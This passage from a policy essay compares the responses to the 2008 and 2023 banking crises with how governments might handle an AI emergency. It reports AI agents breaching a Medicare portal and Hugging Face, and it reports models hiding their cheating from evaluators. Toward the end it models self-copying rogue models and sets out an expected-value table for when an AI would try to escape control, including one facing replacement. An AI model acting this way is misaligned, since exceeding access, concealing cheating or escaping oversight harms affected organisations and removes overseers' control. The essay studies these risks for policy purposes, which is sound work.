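Officials could work on SVB overnight and through a weekend because the bank was closed. If depositors could withdraw millions at any hour, officials might not have that time.

In *How the Financial Authorities Can Respond to AI Threats to Financial Stability*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) argue that AI systems in private firms may react too fast for a central bank that decides case by case. They propose facilities that respond to stress automatically, under rules known to everyone in advance. If the central bank publicly commits to stepping in when prices fall by 10 percent, AI systems have no reason to join a strategy that is profitable only if prices fall by 20 percent. The central bank might never have to act, as with other credible guarantees.

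If the Fed had promised in 2023 to lend automatically to any bank that lost 10 percent of its deposits in a day, SVB would have qualified after about four hours, assuming withdrawals came at an even pace. But with $5.3 billion of collateral at the Fed, it could have borrowed only enough to cover another 75 minutes of withdrawals. Even automatic lending depends on people having valued the collateral and moved it to the Fed beforehand.

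Danielsson and Uthemann accept that traders could game a badly designed rule, which would increase moral hazard. Suppose the central bank promises to pay $90 for a bond that used to trade at $100. If panic has pushed a sound bond down to $85, the central bank should get its money back. If the bond will only ever pay $70, all its owners will sell to the central bank, which will lose $20 on each bond.

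The Bank Term Funding Program gives a mild example of gaming. Its interest rate followed market expectations, and when that rate fell below what the Fed paid on banks' deposits at the Fed, a bank could profit by borrowing from the program and depositing the money there. Scott and Kortje's data suggest that some banks did this until the Fed changed the terms in January 2024. A fully automatic facility would need someone who could change its terms much sooner.

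Automatic lending could also misfire because of faulty data or a hacker who faked a wave of withdrawals. The central bank could limit the damage by lending only part of the money automatically and having officials approve the rest.

Regulators might prefer to switch off an AI system that was making a panic worse. Danielsson and Uthemann doubt this would work well, because perhaps nobody would know how the financial system would behave without one of its main AI systems.

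### AI agents that move deposits

The IMF's *Containing Technology-Driven Bank Runs* (2024) describes AI tools that could instantly move a customer's deposits between banks in search of higher interest or greater safety. By 2026 the technology was closer. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* reports that the broker Robinhood had launched trading by AI agents, and that banks had to decide whether to trust a login from a customer's agent.

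The economist Simon Johnson told a House subcommittee that deposits could leave in "seconds, not minutes" once AI systems spot a weakness, according to Citizen Portal's *Lawmakers and experts warn agentic AI could accelerate bank runs*. He also worried that many people would depend on the same few models.

The second problem could be worse than the first. In Diamond's example, 25 of the 100 depositors need their money early, and the rest should run if more than 56 withdraw. If 32 of the patient depositors use the same AI agent, one false alarm in that agent brings the total to 57. Without the agent, 32 people would have had to make the same mistake separately. (A shared agent could also prevent a run by recognising that its users are better off waiting.)

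*AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026) reports that technical obstacles and customers' inertia make a mass withdrawal by consumer agents unlikely any time soon. The payment records from 2023 support this view, since households barely took part in those runs. Insurance also covers most household savings. Companies with large uninsured balances are a more serious concern. PYMNTS's *The Next Bank Run May Start With an AI Hack, Not Bad Loans* describes how hackers might take over accounts or show customers false balances, and companies' automated systems could then withdraw money before anyone checks.

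Banks could delay very large withdrawals to give people time to check them. But an agent that expects a delay may withdraw earlier, just as Chinese investors probably sold earlier because they expected the trading halts of January 2016. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (Rajan and Ruaño, 2026) describes a simulation that could help test such rules. It uses language models as depositors and limits how quickly each bank can process withdrawals.

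### Warnings about the payment system

An attack on the payment system could cause a crisis even if every bank were sound. *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) reported in June that warnings about the Fed's payment systems had helped draw Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent into AI policy. More capable AI models had increased banks' fears of an outage that would stop them from sending money. In September Christopher Waller, the Fed governor who oversees payments, said AI could make them more secure but also create new risks (Campbell, 2026, *Fed's Waller sees transformative potential in AI payments*).

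These fears predate the latest models. Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2020), in *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*, estimated that an attack on any one of the five most active US banks would affect 38 percent of the payment network on average. A bank that can receive payments but not send them accumulates cash that other banks need for their own payments.

The Fed could lend to the banks that ran short of cash, provided its own systems still worked. It could do much less for the bank under attack. Customers would struggle to tell that bank from an insolvent one, and many might try to leave as soon as payments resumed. Before then, officials would need to show that the bank's records were correct, which could take longer than arranging a loan.

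## Coordinated action by many countries in October 2008

American officials could arrange the March 2023 bank rescue among themselves, but in the autumn of 2008 banks were failing in many countries at once. A government that protected its own banks could start a run on banks in neighbouring countries.

### Guarantees that pulled money across borders

Early on 30 September 2008, after overnight talks, the Irish government announced that it would guarantee the debts of six Irish banks for two years. It wanted to stop a run on one of them, Anglo Irish Bank. According to the Irish Times, the 280-word announcement covered €440 billion of debt, more than twice what Ireland produced in a year.

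Customers of other banks now had a reason to move their money. Ulster Bank operated in Ireland but belonged to the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS), so the guarantee excluded it. Ulster Bank lost £732 million of deposits in four days, according to The Irish Times' *Guarantee 'hit Ulster Bank deposits'*. Its chief executive learned of the guarantee from the news, RTÉ reports, and the Irish Examiner's *Banks backed in 'panic'* says that Alistair Darling, Britain's finance minister, heard about it on BBC radio. The Irish regulator told the guaranteed banks not to advertise their protection, but depositors moved their money anyway. RBS was already close to failing, and the guarantee worsened its shortage of cash.

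Ireland had treated its banks as solvent but short of cash. Two days before the guarantee, the investment bank Merrill Lynch had advised the government that the banks were profitable and well capitalised, apart from their need for cash. The state eventually had to invest €64.2 billion in Irish financial institutions. By the time officials understood the losses, they felt unable to withdraw the guarantee. Kevin Cardiff, a finance ministry official, told the Joint Committee of Inquiry into the Banking Crisis that the guarantee had immediately started bringing in new deposits, according to the committee's *Post-Guarantee Developments*.

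On 4 October the leaders of France, Germany, Britain and Italy met in Paris and agreed to coordinate, but not to set up a common rescue fund. The next day Germany promised to protect all private savings, and Denmark soon guaranteed all bank deposits.

Britain's dispute with Iceland was much worse. About 300,000 British savers had put more than £4 billion into Icesave, the online accounts of the Icelandic bank Landsbanki. When Landsbanki failed on 7 October, Iceland fully protected deposits at domestic branches but did not promise the same to savers abroad. On 8 October Britain froze the bank's British assets under an anti-terrorism law and took over the British subsidiary of Kaupthing, Iceland's largest bank. Kaupthing failed the next day, and Icelandic officials blamed Britain. The dispute over who should repay the savers went to a European court, which ruled for Iceland in January 2013.

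### From the rate cut to the American programme

At noon in London that same Wednesday, six central banks announced interest rate cuts together. The Federal Reserve, the ECB, the Bank of England and the central banks of Canada and Sweden each cut by half a percentage point, and Switzerland's cut by a quarter. China's central bank cut by slightly more than a quarter point the same day but did not join the announcement. The Bank of Japan declared its support but did not cut its rate, which was already only 0.5 percent.

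The governors arranged the rate cuts by telephone, and each central bank then took its own formal decision. The Fed's committee approved the American cut in a conference call on 7 October. The Bank of England brought forward a decision due on Thursday.

Britain had published its bank rescue plan a few hours before the rate cut. The government offered capital to the largest banks, guaranteed their new debt and doubled the central bank's special lending scheme to £200 billion. A bank could use the guarantee only if it raised enough capital, from the state or from private investors. The plan therefore dealt with both possible insolvency and the shortage of cash, which Ireland's guarantee had not done.

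On Friday 10 October the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G7, a group of seven large rich economies, met in Washington. Their statement was unusually short and made five promises:

- prevent the failure of banks important to the whole system;
- get credit and money markets working again;
- make sure banks could raise capital from public as well as private sources;
- keep national deposit guarantees strong and consistent with one another;
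- restart the markets for mortgages and other bundled loans.

The fourth promise dealt with the trouble Ireland had caused. None of the five came with an amount or a deadline.

The leaders of the euro countries met in Paris on Sunday 12 October. Britain does not use the euro, but Prime Minister Gordon Brown came to explain his plan. The leaders agreed on a similar outline, in which each country would guarantee new bank debt for up to five years and supply capital where necessary. On Monday, Germany and France announced their amounts, and Britain said it would put £37 billion into three banks. The United States followed on Tuesday with its purchases of bank shares and its own debt guarantee.

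| Country | Announced | Capital for banks | Guarantee of new bank debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 8 October | £50 billion | £250 billion |
| Germany | 13 October | €80 billion | €400 billion |
| France | 13 October | €40 billion | €320 billion |
| United States | 14 October | $250 billion | No overall limit, but a cap for each bank |

The Fed also removed the limits on its swap lines with the central banks of the euro area, Britain, Switzerland and Japan, which used them to lend dollars to their own banks.

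### Did the countries act together?

The rate cut did not stop the panic. The S&P 500 lost 18 percent that week. It rose almost 12 percent on Monday 13 October, after the weekend's announcements, but fell 9 percent on Wednesday.

Lending between banks is a better guide, because the guarantees were meant to revive it. The gap between the rate banks charged each other for three-month dollar loans and the expected central bank rate peaked at about 3.6 percentage points on 10 October and fell to roughly 1.2 points by the end of the year. This is good evidence that the measures worked as a group, but governments announced so many of them within a week that nobody can say how much the coordination itself added.

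The countries arguably acted in parallel more than together. Each government used its own money to rescue its own banks, on its own terms. Britain's preference shares paid 12 percent a year and the American ones 5 percent. Ireland kept its much broader guarantee even though the ECB's president asked it on 16 October to exclude short-term interbank deposits (The Irish Times, *Irish bank guarantee, included short-term interbank deposits, despite ECB request*). Only the rate cut was truly joint, and it was probably the least important of the main measures.

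But parallel action was most of what was needed. To use invented figures, suppose a bank has to borrow €100 billion, and pays 4 percent with a state guarantee or 6 percent without one. If only its foreign rivals have a guarantee, it pays €2 billion a year more than they do to borrow the same amount. Once Britain had acted, every government with large banks therefore had a selfish reason to follow, and nobody had to enforce the agreement. The meetings mainly helped governments choose similar measures and announce them at nearly the same time, so depositors had less to gain from moving their money.

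Several things made this possible in a week. The G7 ministers were already due in Washington for the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund. Central bank governors met every two months in Basel, and some had known each other for much longer. Bernanke and Mervyn King, the Bank of England's governor, had worked in neighbouring offices at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1983. Every large economy faced frozen credit markets, and by October most officials agreed that banks needed capital as well as cash. Britain had also produced a plan that other countries could adapt over a weekend, which was much easier than negotiating a new one.

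### Chatham House on three crises

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, March 2026), a study for the London policy institute Chatham House, examines whether a crisis could bring governments to agree on AI when ordinary diplomacy has failed. It identifies four factors that decide whether a crisis produces effective rules: how people frame it, whether somebody has legitimate authority to act, whether institutions already exist to carry out decisions, and whether the main players' incentives align. It applies them to the financial crisis, COVID-19 and WannaCry, a malicious program that infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day in May 2017.

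| Factor | 2008 | WannaCry | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | Shared account of how the panic spread | Untargeted attack through a known software flaw | Disputed origin and distrust of experts |
| Authority | Central banks and finance ministries | In Britain, a new cybersecurity centre with technical credibility | World Health Organization, without power to enforce |
| Institutions | G20, ministries and central banks | Informal contacts at home, almost nothing internationally | Too weak to coordinate states |
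| Incentives | All major economies hit at once | Harm spread at random | Governments competed for vaccines and blamed each other |

Chatham House concludes that the response of 2008 succeeded because harm was symmetric, institutions already existed, the cause was clear and authority was concentrated. But the harm was less symmetric and the cause less clear than this suggests. Iceland lost its three largest banks in a week while Canada lost none, and American officials misread the problem for about a year, so the shared diagnosis came late. Three chosen cases also can't establish which factors matter most. The study focuses more on lasting rules than on the first hours of an emergency, but a fast response can succeed without producing many rules. A single security researcher stopped WannaCry on the first evening by buying a web domain, and the attack led to few new international rules.

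The study's most practical proposal is to draft agreements before governments are ready to sign them. Its example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which phases down a group of gases used in refrigeration. An American-led draft was complete years before governments were willing to adopt it. For AI, Chatham House suggests fixing the scope and main duties in advance, building the rest from parts that governments can adapt to the crisis, and using existing enforcement bodies where possible. Crossing an agreed red line, such as AI-assisted design of a biological weapon, could trigger parts of the agreement.

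A draft can save governments weeks of work on wording, but it does not help when a government does not want to act. Kigali is also weak evidence about a crisis that unfolds in hours. Britain's plan of 8 October is a closer model because each country could adopt its measures under its own law, without first agreeing to a treaty.

### The American and Chinese incident channel

The United States and China are the two governments whose cooperation would matter most. During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a regular AI dialogue and to create a channel for AI incidents (Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese text). Participants in RAND's exercise had wished for something like this channel. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit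 produced no formal AI agreement.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who speaks for the administration on the dialogue, said it should also cover how to test advanced models before release. But President Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

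In mid-November the US-China channel was still mostly an intention. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff it, which incidents the two would have to report or what should happen after an alert. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) discusses a possible model, the nuclear risk reduction centres. Washington and Moscow agreed to set these up in 1987, and they keep a line open around the clock.

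Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That could prevent some disasters, but it does not establish whom an official should call about an escaped model. Three days before the meeting, the United States had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the dispute over chips as unresolved. The leaders were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

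Even a simple telephone line would be worth having. American and Chinese security experts warn that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, either government might have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked it (AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026)). A prompt call could prevent a terrible mistake, provided the person receiving it believed the caller. The staff of a new line would lack the years of dealings that central bankers had with one another by October 2008, so they should probably start with minor incidents and regular test calls.

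### When the crisis starts inside one country's company

A small case from 2026 shows how different the starting position would be. On 19 June an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents released by the Australian government:

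| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a government address meant for tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff notice the email | 84 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records, so this was an incident rather than an emergency. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese still complained that the company had taken "way too long" (ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026)).

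Governments united in 2008 mainly because their countries were suffering similar harm. In an AI emergency, the harm would probably differ between countries at first. Australia suffered the breach, while the company employed people and paid taxes in the United States. In a serious case, the home government would have to weigh damage abroad against the loss of one of its most valuable firms. Harm might become similar everywhere once a model had spread to many countries, but by then the model would be much harder to contain.

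Countries would also take longer to agree on the cause. In 2008 every central bank could see its own money markets freeze. The evidence about an AI agent is mostly in its developer's logs, and Australian ministers were not confident that they knew what this one had done until OpenAI briefed officials on 22 September. A hostile government might not believe such a briefing, and the dispute could then resemble the one over the origin of COVID-19, with less time to settle it.

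Existing institutions could help allies more than rivals. Several governments have AI safety institutes that test models together, and Chatham House proposes building cross-border response teams on that network. The network has nothing like a central bank's power to act the same morning. An easier improvement, suggested by the Medicare email, would be for every government to give the main developers a staffed emergency contact, and for every developer to do the same for governments.

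Authority is the one condition that might be easier to meet in an AI emergency. If the dangerous model is still on its developer's own machines, the company or its home government can stop it without any other country's agreement. Once copies reach servers abroad, that advantage is gone, because each government can order shutdowns only on its own territory. Suppose there are copies in ten countries, and each country has an independent 90 percent chance of finding and stopping its copies in time. The chance that all ten succeed is about 35 percent (0.9¹⁰). A copy that survived in one country could start the spread again, whereas in October 2008 nine guarantees out of ten would still have protected most of the banking system.

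In an AI emergency, governments would also often have an incentive not to copy each other. Matching a neighbour's bank guarantee in 2008 helped a country's own banks, but matching a neighbour's suspension of a popular AI model would hurt a country's own users, and refusing might win business for its developers. Countries would have a selfish reason to follow only if they believed the model endangered them as well. The most useful thing the first government could send them may therefore be a technical package containing evidence of the danger, a way to recognise copies of the model and instructions for isolating them. As with the British plan, other countries could use it within days under their own laws, and they could check part of the evidence themselves.

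## Political backlash after emergency rescues

In October 2008, governments with large banks copied one another's rescues within days. Many voters soon resented those rescues, including the ones that worked. In Diamond's example, a guarantee that stops a run saves depositors $68, but they never see the loss they avoided, only that the bank's managers still have their jobs. Rasmussen Reports' *68% Say Bank Bailout Money Went To Those Who Caused Meltdown* covers a May 2011 American poll in which 61 percent also called the bailouts a bad idea.

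### How the House voted

The House of Representatives rejected TARP on 29 September 2008 by 228 votes to 205, although the leaders of both parties supported it. Democrats voted 140 to 95 in favour and Republicans 133 to 65 against, according to Scoop's *Dems Voting Yes On Bailout Got 2x More From Banks*. Binder and Spindel (2008) argued that members put their own electoral safety ahead of the nation's financial welfare, which their leaders had asked them to vote for. The only reliable supporters were about two dozen retiring members, as Good Authority points out. Many on the left complained that the bill did little for people losing their homes, while conservatives objected to such a large government intervention.

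Mian, Sufi and Trebbi (2009), in *The Political Economy of the U.S. Mortgage Default Crisis*, studied the second vote, on 3 October, when the bill passed. Members with more conservative voting records were more likely to vote no, and those who had received more money from the financial industry were more likely to vote yes. Mortgage defaults in a member's district made no clear difference, although in July, Republicans from districts with many defaults had been more likely to support a bill to help homeowners refinance.

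Donors may give to politicians who already agree with them, so Mian and colleagues looked at 24 members of Congress who were not running again. They found almost no connection between past donations and how these members voted. This suggests that donations influenced the votes of members who needed money for their next campaign. But the group was small, and retiring members also have less to fear from angry voters.

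Between the two votes, 58 members switched from no to yes. Share prices had crashed after the first vote, so members could see part of the disaster the bill's supporters had warned about. The new bill also contained tax breaks and raised the deposit insurance limit from $100,000 to $250,000, which gave members other reasons to switch.

### The AIG bonuses

In March 2009 AIG paid about $165 million in bonuses to staff of the unit whose bets had nearly destroyed it. The sum was less than a tenth of 1 percent of what the government had committed to the company. The contracts dated from before the rescue, and officials believed that AIG had to honour them. But the public found bonuses much easier to understand than credit default swaps. Within days the House voted 328 to 93 for a 90 percent tax on bonuses at firms that had received large amounts of rescue money, though the Senate never voted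 on it.

Officials could have dealt with pay much more easily in September 2008, when AIG had no other lender. The Fed demanded most of the company in exchange for its loan, but did not require changes to the pay contracts.

### What TARP cost and what people believed

TARP paid out $444 billion and lost $31 billion, according to the final report of the Congressional Budget Office (2024).

| Part of TARP | Paid out | Result for the government |
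|---|---|---|
| Bank shares | $205 billion | $16 billion gain |
| Extra help for Citigroup and Bank of America | $40 billion | $8 billion gain |
| AIG | $68 billion | $15 billion loss |
| Car companies | $80 billion | $12 billion loss |
| Investment partnerships | $19 billion | $3 billion gain |
| Mortgage programmes | $31 billion | $31 billion loss |

The gains on banks and partnerships cancelled out the losses on AIG and the car companies, so TARP's net cost equals the cost of its mortgage programmes, which mostly gave grants. In April 2009 the Congressional Budget Office had expected TARP to lose $356 billion, according to the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *CBO's Latest Estimate of TARP*.

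Few voters knew that the government was recovering the money it had spent rescuing banks. In October 2010 the Treasury expected a $16 billion profit on the bank rescues, but 60 percent of likely voters in a Bloomberg News poll thought most of the money was lost. A month later, Pew Research Center's *Few Aware of TARP Repayment, Inflation Rate* (2010) found that only 16 percent knew banks had repaid more than half of their loans, while just as many thought banks had repaid nothing.

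People could know all this and still reasonably think the deal was unfair. Suppose the government pays $100 for shares that are equally likely to end up worth $120 or $40. The shares are worth $80 on average, so the government has given the bank's owners $20, even if it later sells the shares for $120. The Congressional Oversight Panel's February 2009 estimate suggested that the Treasury had overpaid in this way.

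Homeowners had the clearest grievance. The Treasury announced $50 billion of TARP money to help them avoid foreclosure but spent only $31 billion, and the programmes did not close until 2023. The July 2008 bill had offered government insurance for up to $300 billion of refinanced mortgages, but lenders had to agree to reduce what borrowers owed, and Mian and colleagues report that the scheme led to few new deals. Nine banks, by contrast, accepted $125 billion in one afternoon. Banks were easier to help because the Treasury needed only nine signatures, while mortgage relief meant changing huge numbers of separate loans.

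### Elections after a crisis

*Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015) compares votes before and after banking crises, using 827 national elections in 20 advanced economies from 1870 to 2014 and allowing for economic growth and inflation. In its data on extremist parties, which start in 1919, the far right's share of the vote rose by about 30 percent on average within five years of a crisis, for example from 10 percent of the vote to 13. The far left made no similar gain. Since the Second World War, governing parties have also lost about 4 percentage points after a crisis, and parliaments have split into more parties.

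Neither ordinary recessions nor deep slumps without a banking crisis had these effects, and most of the changes faded within ten years. But the study measures the effect of crises, so it cannot show how much of that effect came from anger about rescues. Voters who lost jobs or savings had other reasons to turn against the government, and they might have punished it more if it had let the banks fail.

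*Tough Votes, Mixed Support* (Heimlich, 2010) reports that in June 2010, 49 percent of Americans were less likely to vote for a candidate who had supported TARP, while only 14 percent were more likely to. Among Republicans, 63 percent were less likely to. By then one Republican senator had lost his seat over his vote for TARP, according to the Associated Press' *Bailout vote could claim GOP lawmakers*. John Boozman, a congressman from Arkansas who also voted for it, had to explain his vote during the campaign but still won his party's nomination for the Senate, according to KPBS's *TARP Puts Some Republicans On The Defensive* (2010).

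TARP seems to have done little damage to Democrats in the November 2010 general election. The Monkey Cage's *Which Roll Call Votes Hurt the Democrats?* (2010) compared Democrats who had voted for each of four controversial bills with those who had not. Democrats lost an estimated 4.5 percentage points for supporting health care reform, 2.8 for the economic stimulus and 2.1 for a climate bill. Supporting TARP had no measurable effect, perhaps because a Republican president had proposed it and many Republicans had voted for it. *One Vote Out of Step?* (Nyhan, McGhee and colleagues, 2012) also found a significant penalty for supporting health care reform.

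These results probably understate the electoral danger of voting for a rescue, because the members who most feared their voters could vote no, and the Monkey Cage analysis leaves out the Republican primaries, where the anger was strongest.

### Less anger in 2020, more in 2023

Congress responded to public anger over the rescues with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which left the Fed and the FDIC with less freedom to act in the next crisis.

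The government spent far more in 2020 and provoked less anger. A virus had caused the crisis, rather than the banks, and most households received help themselves. The Senate passed the main relief law 96 to 0, and the government soon sent most adults up to $1,200. People did complain about large restaurant chains that took loans intended for small businesses, and several chains returned the money.

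When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, there were again people to blame. Its managers had taken an obvious risk with interest rates, and its chief executive had sold $3.6 million of shares less than two weeks before the failure. Many of the depositors the government protected were technology companies and wealthy investors. Officials had learned something from 2008. They removed the managers, let shareholders lose their money and charged the cost to other banks, but critics still called the rescue a bailout.

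### Could the terms of 2008 have been fairer?

Bernanke and colleagues argue that officials who stop to punish the guilty during a panic may hurt everyone else. Officials offered generous terms in October 2008 partly to attract healthy banks.

Critics of TARP can point to others who got better terms. In September 2008, the month the Treasury requested TARP, Warren Buffett's company invested $5 billion in Goldman Sachs at 10 percent a year. Three weeks later, the Treasury offered Goldman and eight other banks $125 billion in capital at 5 percent. Charging Buffett's rate would have brought in another $6.25 billion a year. Britain charged 12 percent, and the chief executive of RBS had to leave.

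But tougher terms had drawbacks. Barclays avoided the British government's money by raising capital from investors in the Gulf. A weaker bank that refused help might have found no investors and set off another run. Britain also lost money on RBS, because it put in £45.5 billion and had recovered only about £35 billion when it sold its last shares in 2025. The officials' defence is fairly convincing on the price of capital but less so on AIG's bonuses, because AIG could hardly have refused a condition on pay.

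### Anger before an AI emergency

Public attention to the dangers of AI surged in September 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned of human extinction. In the same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI. The public was much less prepared to blame banks before 2007 than it is to blame AI companies now.

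*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026), published by the news site Axios in October, reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately planning for a public revolt after an AI catastrophe. They think the most likely cause is a cyberattack that cuts people off from their banks, the internet or even power and water. Many insiders expected a major event within six to twelve months, but this is an informal guess, and the article does not name them. OpenAI said it rehearses many scenarios and does not treat them as inevitable.

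The companies are concentrating on briefing members of Congress. They see no chance of regulation passing now, but they want to influence the laws politicians will turn to after a disaster. Firms that may be at fault for that disaster are thus writing the break-the-glass plan for it. If the government has no draft of its own, it may have to choose between the companies' version and whatever angry legislators can pass that week.

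Some existing proposals would not do much in the first days of an emergency. Curi mentions bills to ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development or require a kill switch. A pause, like MIRI's halt, would do nothing about models that had already escaped or been downloaded. The kill switch has support from both parties and some companies, but experts doubt that anyone could turn off all AI systems.

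Voters may also struggle to agree on whom to blame. In a recent attack on South Korean financial firms, a hacker allegedly used tools based on Chinese models to steal the data of tens of thousands of bank customers, then asked Anthropic's Claude Code where to sell it. Voters could blame the hacker, the developers or the banks.

A successful response to an AI emergency might be even less popular than TARP, whose defenders could at least point to the money that banks had repaid. If officials prevented an attack by suspending a widely used model for three days, millions of people would lose a service they rely on, and nobody would see the attack. If the government also compensated cloud companies or paid the developer's engineers to help, it would seem to be rewarding the industry that caused the trouble.

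A Democratic aide told Axios that the parties can cooperate in a real crisis, as they did in 2008 and during COVID-19. The 2008 example is only partly reassuring, because the House agreed to act only after a crash.

### Terms to settle in advance

Governments could reduce some of this anger by deciding who pays before they know which company will be at fault. The TARP law required the president to propose, after five years, a way to recover any losses from the financial industry. President Barack Obama proposed a fee on large banks as early as 2010, but Congress never passed one. In 2023, the law already required the FDIC to recover its costs from banks, so Congress did not have to vote. A similar law could charge AI developers for an emergency response, with any company at fault paying the largest share.

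A heavy charge could tempt a company to hide an incident. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company would owe $500 million and thinks there is a 60 percent chance that somebody else will discover the incident. Hiding it would cost $300 million on average, which is less than reporting it. If the law halved the charge for companies that report at once, reporting would cost $250 million and become the cheaper choice. After a disaster, the discount would look like leniency, which is a good reason to agree on it beforehand.

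Time limits would also help reduce backlash, especially on orders to suspend a model and on payments to companies. TARP's time limit did little for its reputation. The Treasury could make no new commitments after October 2010, but it did not recover its last investment until September 2023. If a suspended AI service came back on the promised date, people would notice more quickly that the emergency measure had ended.

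Officials could also promise to publish a report within, say, 30 days explaining what they feared, what evidence they had, and which companies received money. They would have to leave out details that could help an attacker, but an independent panel could check what they withheld. The polls of 2010 suggest that many voters would never hear about the report. It would still give legislators who had supported the response something to show their voters. Officials who knew it was coming might also be more careful about assurances like the one Paulson gave about the health of nine banks.

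## Where the comparison with a lender of last resort fails, and what carries over

An emergency response is easier to defend if its terms are settled in advance, but it may still fail. In 2008 central banks could lend nearly unlimited amounts of their own currency to frightened creditors. An AI emergency differs from a bank run in several ways that seem to rule out a similar response, though each difference is only partial.

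### Copying does not depend on belief

A believed promise ends a bank run because fear causes the withdrawals. It does nothing to a model that is copying itself. Suppose the number of copies doubles every eight hours, and responders then find and stop a fraction *f* of them. Every eight hours the number changes by a factor of:

2 × (1 − *f*)

| Share stopped every eight hours | Copies at the start | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
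|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 32 | 2,048 |
| 40% | 4 | 7 | 21 |
| 60% | 4 | 2 | 0 or 1 |

In this example, which uses invented figures, responders make progress only if they stop more than half the copies in each period, and public confidence has no effect on the result. A response slightly below that threshold fails, just as a guarantee that is too small fails to stop a run.

In practice, the model's copying would slow once it ran out of servers it could rent or break into. Banks and card companies could help by freezing the accounts used to pay for the servers. Arranging this may be a finance ministry's most direct way to slow the copying itself.

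What people believe also matters more in an AI emergency than the formula suggests. Hospitals might switch off safe software, depositors might empty sound banks, and a government might mistake an accident for an attack by another government. A credible announcement could prevent some of this damage even while the copying continued.

### Nothing in AI is as elastic as money

In AI, the nearest things to a central bank's money are spare computing power, early access to advanced models for defenders, and trained staff.

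After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. At an assumed price of $3 an hour per chip, that would rent about 46,000 AI chips for a month. Governments and companies could redirect chips within days, but making many more takes far longer. Computing power could therefore run out, as could the foreign currency that Britain spent defending the pound in 1992.

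Access for defenders can grow much faster. A developer could open a model to thousands of security teams within hours if it had enough computing power to serve them. But Hugging Face said that safety controls meant to stop hackers had prevented it from using American models to investigate its own breach (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Silicon Valley Bank had a similar problem in 2023, when it owned collateral it could not get to the Fed in time. Developers could check defenders' identities beforehand and relax the controls for them in an emergency. They would still have to limit this access, because an attacker could steal a defender's account.

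Trained staff are the hardest resource to add. Jake Braun, a former White House deputy cyber director, argues in Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) that meetings with industry need supporting staff to do the analysis and talk to operators. A list of outside experts would not increase the number of experts if several incidents happened at once.

### Some losses are permanent

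In a financial panic, doing too much is often safer than doing too little, partly because a government can recover money it did not need to spend. Public money also repaired many of the mistakes of 1933, but money could not bring back people who died if a water system failed.

Financial crises also do permanent harm, for example to people who lose their homes, and many AI incidents may cost only money. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) cites scenarios based on past cyberattacks, accidents and natural disasters, with costs from millions of dollars to billions or more, all well below a national catastrophe. Jackson expects such incidents to become routine, because failures in complex, tightly connected systems can combine in ways that nobody foresees.

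Compensation can cover much of the harm from these incidents, but not in the rare worst cases. Shutting down essential services could also kill people, so the financial rule of doing too much when in doubt is a poor guide to such a shutdown.

### An opponent that may hide or adapt

Traders can act strategically in a financial crisis. In 1992 some sold pounds to bet against the British government, and traders can also game a badly designed lending rule. But they want profit, so they stop when they no longer expect to make money. A hostile hacker or AI system might accept losses, watch the response and change its methods.

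The Hugging Face breach is mixed evidence that AI systems behave this way. The cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward says the agent had been given a task and cheated to complete it (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*). A Hugging Face investigator similarly said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). But an OpenAI technical report found that models sometimes tried to hide their cheating from the evaluator. So a system may conceal what it is doing without aiming to harm the people looking for it.

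### Could containment deter an AI system?

Gruetzemacher argues that credible containment could deter a hostile AI system, because strong defences would make it harder to plan a successful escape from human control. Paulson similarly hoped that having his "bazooka" would mean he didn't need to use it.

Suppose a system values a successful escape at 100, staying in normal use at 20 and being contained at 0. It gains by trying to escape only if its chance of success is above 20 percent. A system that expects its developer to replace it soon might value staying in use at only 1, so it would try to escape if its chance of success were above 1 percent. Suppose also that containment works 90 percent of the time if leaders order it.

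| Chance that leaders order containment | Chance that an escape succeeds | System that expects to stay in use | System about to be replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | Tries | Tries |
| 90% | 19% | Does not try | Tries |

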